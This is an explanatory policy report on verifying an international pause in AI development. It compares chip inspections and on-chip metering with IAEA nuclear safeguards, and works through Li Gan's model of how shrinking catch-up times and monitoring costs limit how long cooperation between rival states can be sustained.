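*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also classes physical inspection as deployable now, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. On-chip metering, in which the chip itself counts its operations, could monitor continuously, but it would need 18 months to four years of development and about four more years to become widespread enough. The two papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later one cites the ratings by Barnett and colleagues for both inspections and on-chip controls.

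The later paper is also less confident about continuous monitoring. It cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and co-authors, who think that the highest level of assurance, with monitoring designed to detect active deception, is not yet feasible. Both judgements can be right, because governments could put cameras and inspectors in a data centre now, but working out what the chips are computing is much harder when the owner wants to mislead them. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic was 95% accurate in cooperative settings, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

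Most proposals combine several methods. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras. Three detailed verification reports from 2025 (Baker and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart) include both, along with measurements on and around the chips and challenge inspections of suspected sites. Only the MIRI draft also requires owners to bring their chips together in monitored facilities.

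Koopmanschap and Barten think this regime would be enough for known sites, because the authorities can cut the power if everything else fails. That seems technically right, but the regime could be expensive, since many chips might have to stand idle until monitoring methods mature. It also does not help against a government that refuses to let anyone near the switch.

### Chips compared with plutonium

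Inspectors could use the IAEA's accounting methods to check where chips are, but would learn little about how they are used. A state that wants to make a bomb from declared plutonium has to remove it from the store, so an inspector can discover the loss by measuring what is left. Chips can train a forbidden model without leaving their racks, so the next count would find them all present. Training also doesn't use chips up, so a data centre can start another run the same day, whereas a state that has turned eight kilograms of plutonium into one weapon needs more plutonium for the next.

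One way to lengthen breakout time, even at a large site, is to restrict what the chips can do. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow network cables could therefore let a data centre serve its customers but prevent it from training models. This would work at least until developers found ways to train over slow connections, as some have begun to do.

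Progress in algorithms creates a deeper problem for any fixed interval. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and co-authors that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the numbers in the draft would become outdated quickly:

| Years after the start | FLOP for the same capability | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 16 H100s | Cluster limit that keeps the 5 years |
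|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months | 5.3 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3.2 days | 7 months | 1.8 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 26 hours | 2 months | 0.6 H100s |

The IAEA could leave its conversion times unchanged for two decades, but an inspection interval for chips would be three times too long after one year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and co-authors estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another jump of that size would shorten a 29-day run to four days, possibly with little warning.

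The MIRI draft allows thresholds to be lowered. In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could lower them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The technical body would also test newly trained models to find out how much capability a given amount of compute now produces.

But a lower threshold only keeps the same capability off limits. Restoring the lost time would also require lowering the cluster limit, which after three years would be below a single H100. Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor consumer computers and doubt that they could, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms, a restriction they admit is controversial. The 16-chip limit seems to depend on that restriction at least as much as on inspectors.

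*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends that regulators eventually supplement compute thresholds with tests of what models can do. Such tests would help a regulator decide whether to allow a model's release, but they are less useful for preventing a dangerous model from being trained, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

Inspectors can take back stolen plutonium if they find it, but seizing the chips used to train a model does not remove copies the owner has stored elsewhere. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier to notice. For models already public when the agreement begins, Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using them and ban only further training above 10^23 FLOP. For new models, they insist on stopping the training run before it produces a dangerous model.

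Late detection is much less useful for AI training than it is for the IAEA, because a trained model needs no further assembly. The IAEA's conversion time leaves out the assembly of the weapon, so an inspector who discovers a theft just as the parts are ready may still have time to act before there is a working bomb. For the three-day run on 10,000 chips, monitors would have to raise the alarm early enough for someone to verify it and cut the power before training ends.

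## A model of a pause in which the time to respond shrinks

The IAEA compares the time inspectors take to find a violation with the time the violator needs, but leaves out how long anyone then takes to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this response time. Gan models two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development, and asks how long each would have to react if the other secretly continued. Gan doesn't cite the timeliness goal, but reasons in much the same way.

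The scenario draws on Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Developers train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent.

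*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, by Rodriguez and Cox, summarises an interview about the plan. By their account, about 99% of AI-relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open projects. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy what the other had built since signing it, by using kill switches or striking data centres placed in third countries for that purpose.

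### Adding the response to the rule

Gan calls the country that is ahead the leader and the other the follower. Suppose the follower secretly resumes its research while the leader keeps to the pause. The leader needs some time to find out, D, and some time to restart its own programme, ℓ. It will still be ahead when it restarts only if

D + ℓ < T

where T is the catch-up time, which the follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. (If the pause is due to end before the leader could respond, the time left in the pause replaces D + ℓ.) Catch-up time takes the place of conversion time. Subtracting the restart delay, T − ℓ, gives the response window, within which the leader must discover the violation. Nothing in the IAEA's rule corresponds to ℓ, which is why Cochran could object that even timely detection left diplomats only days to act.

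American officials had already separated these steps when they negotiated START, the treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. Gan cites a May 1989 government assessment that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time.

A month later, National Security Council staff made a similar argument in a paper attached to Scowcroft's *Meeting with the National Security Council*, a memorandum to President Bush. The American position at the time required inspectors to detect virtually any cheating. The staff suggested looking only for cheating that would give the Soviet Union an important military advantage, and finding it in time for an effective military reaction. They expected the hardest part to be deciding how much cheating would give such an advantage. An extra 500 weapons would probably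 not matter if each side had 10,000, but might if each had 1,000.

Gan's condition has no separate term for the time needed to judge what a finding means, so D or ℓ has to include that time, which could be long. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective responses to violations "probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes".

### Why catch-up time falls during the pause

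In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind, yet it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. At first it gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, meaning that it picks up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover most of the last stretch by its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

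T = (1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that diffusion closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research.

The pause keeps G fixed, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a country needs four times as much of it to do research twice as fast, so a doubles every year. A secret programme launched a year into the pause has the same distance to cover as one launched on the first day, but it starts out doing research twice as fast.

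In the simple formula, doubling *a* reduces a catch-up time of 12 months to about 8.2, and doubling *a* again reduces it to about 5.1. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The time falls by less than half each year because diffusion gets no faster.

A fixed deadline for detecting violations can fail if the time to respond shrinks during the pause. Suppose the two countries agree at the outset that inspectors must find any violation within a year, which is roughly how long the follower would initially need to catch up. The follower starts cheating at month 12 of a two-year pause, and inspectors discover it ten months later. They have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader about six weeks before the discovery.

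If inspections never missed anything and the leader could restart in a month, the condition would allow up to 11 months between visits at the start of the pause, about 7.6 months one year in, and 4.7 months two years in. These intervals are far longer than the hours or days a large cluster would need to pass MIRI's training threshold, because Gan's violator has to complete a research programme, not just one training run.

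### How much monitoring deters a violation

Gan then asks how much monitoring two governments would need, and whether they would pay for it. Each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret, with these payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while its rival advances | 0.6 |

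Each country's payoff combines the value of surviving (set at 1), the value of controlling what happens afterwards (set at 4), what it loses by developing or pausing, and the chance of catastrophe, which rises from 10% if both pause to 40% if both race. Without monitoring, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0.

Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month. The probability of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). After a finding in time, the rival restarts, because racing pays it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, and the violator gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. A country therefore complies if

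2.5 ≥ 3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw))

This simplifies to m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ measures the temptation to cheat and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, since Gan's main example sets the restart delay to zero. Deterrence then requires 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. At that rate, the chance of detecting a violation in time is only 32%.

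Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. The required rate reaches this maximum 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Until then cooperation is "supportable", in Gan's term, though both countries might still race if each expected the other to. Afterwards the countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would lower their payoffs by more than the agreement raises them.

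The IAEA aimed for a 90% chance of detection in its stricter accounting checks. To reach that over 12 months, monitoring would have to produce ln(10)/12, or about 0.19, findings a month, which is six times the deterrent rate. Each country would lose about 5.2 from monitoring at that rate, more than its gain of 1.5. The highest rate the countries would accept gives a 49% chance of detection over the same period.

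A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives a general version of this threshold. A state complies if its chance of escaping detection is below 1/(1 + d/b), where d is its gain from undetected cheating and b is its loss if inspectors catch it. In Gan's example, the gain is 0.7 and the loss is 1.5, both relative to pausing, so the threshold is again 68%.

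By the same formula, inspectors would need a 90% chance of detection if the gain were nine times the loss. A government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might weigh the gain and the loss that way. Since nobody knows how a rival government weighs them, treaty drafters have good reason to aim for a chance of detection well above 32%.

### When to inspect

Because findings in Gan's model arrive at random, a violator cannot time its cheating to fall between visits. In-person inspections are easier to anticipate. Avenhaus reports a result from *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) about a state that wants its violation to last as long as possible. A thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find the violation, and one earlier visit finds any violation already under way with probability p.

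If there are no false alarms, the best time for that earlier visit is p/(1 + p) of the way through the year. If the visit is certain to detect a violation, it should come at the halfway point, since the state can then gain only six months, whether it starts on the first day or just after the inspectors leave. If the visit has only a 50% chance of detecting one, it should come after four months, because a violation that began on the first day may go undetected then and run all year.

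Inspectors do better if the state cannot observe the visit, in which case they should pick its date at random. If the inspection is perfect, the longest average run the state can achieve then falls from six months to about 4.4 months. A data centre's operator will notice when inspectors arrive, so remote measurements or re-running a secretly chosen sample of work would come closer to an unobserved visit.

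Avenhaus and Canty assume that a month of undetected cheating is worth the same at any time of year. In Gan's pause, a later violation takes less time to succeed, so inspections should become more frequent as the pause goes on.

### What moves the date

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time, and the date at which cooperation stops being supportable moves a good deal:

| Assumption changed | Last month of supportable cooperation |
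|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has the leader's computing power | Never supportable |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months comes from the proposed three-year length of the pause. After 31.8 months, a violator could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. A one-month delay in restarting shortens cooperation by about four months, so it would be worth preparing the response in advance.

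A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months without any diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At half the baseline cost, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, so the two countries could at least begin an agreement.

If the countries are also equal in capability, a violator is ahead as soon as it starts, so whether cooperation holds depends on how large a lead is decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, cooperation can never be sustained at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

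### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project. The model's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, which is earlier than Plan A's pause, and lasts three years instead of five. The 18.9 months are therefore not a forecast for Plan A. Findings in the model are always true and public, but in a real pause a false alarm could restart the race.

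The response also depends on the payoffs. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those the scenario produces, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower win than restart the race, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. After 6.1 months, safety research has lowered the risk enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation lasts only until month 0.1.

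Gan also treats being overtaken as defeat. In the simulation, however, a leader that waited out the full three years would still be first, in month 39.6, to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's breakout therefore matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

The model assumes that the follower can run its entire normal research programme in secret. If it could hide only 1% of that computing power, its research would be ten times slower, and the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about 28 months, as long as the hidden computing power did not grow. The response window therefore depends heavily on how well inspectors can find undeclared data centres. A cap on chip production, which the MIRI draft allows, would make the window shrink more slowly. Plan A's kill switches might reverse some of the shrinkage if the violator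 relied on declared chips.

The response in Gan's model is also unusually orderly, since a public finding leads directly to a restart. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* uses the bombing of Iran to argue that accurate inspection is not enough. Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which is much harder for inspectors to establish than large-scale enrichment.

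The 2015 nuclear deal kept Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the deal might have prevented the crisis if it had survived. With AI, Brundage thinks some dangerous changes could plausibly take hours or even seconds, though others might take months. If a breakout took only hours, governments would have to agree on their response before anyone broke the rules.
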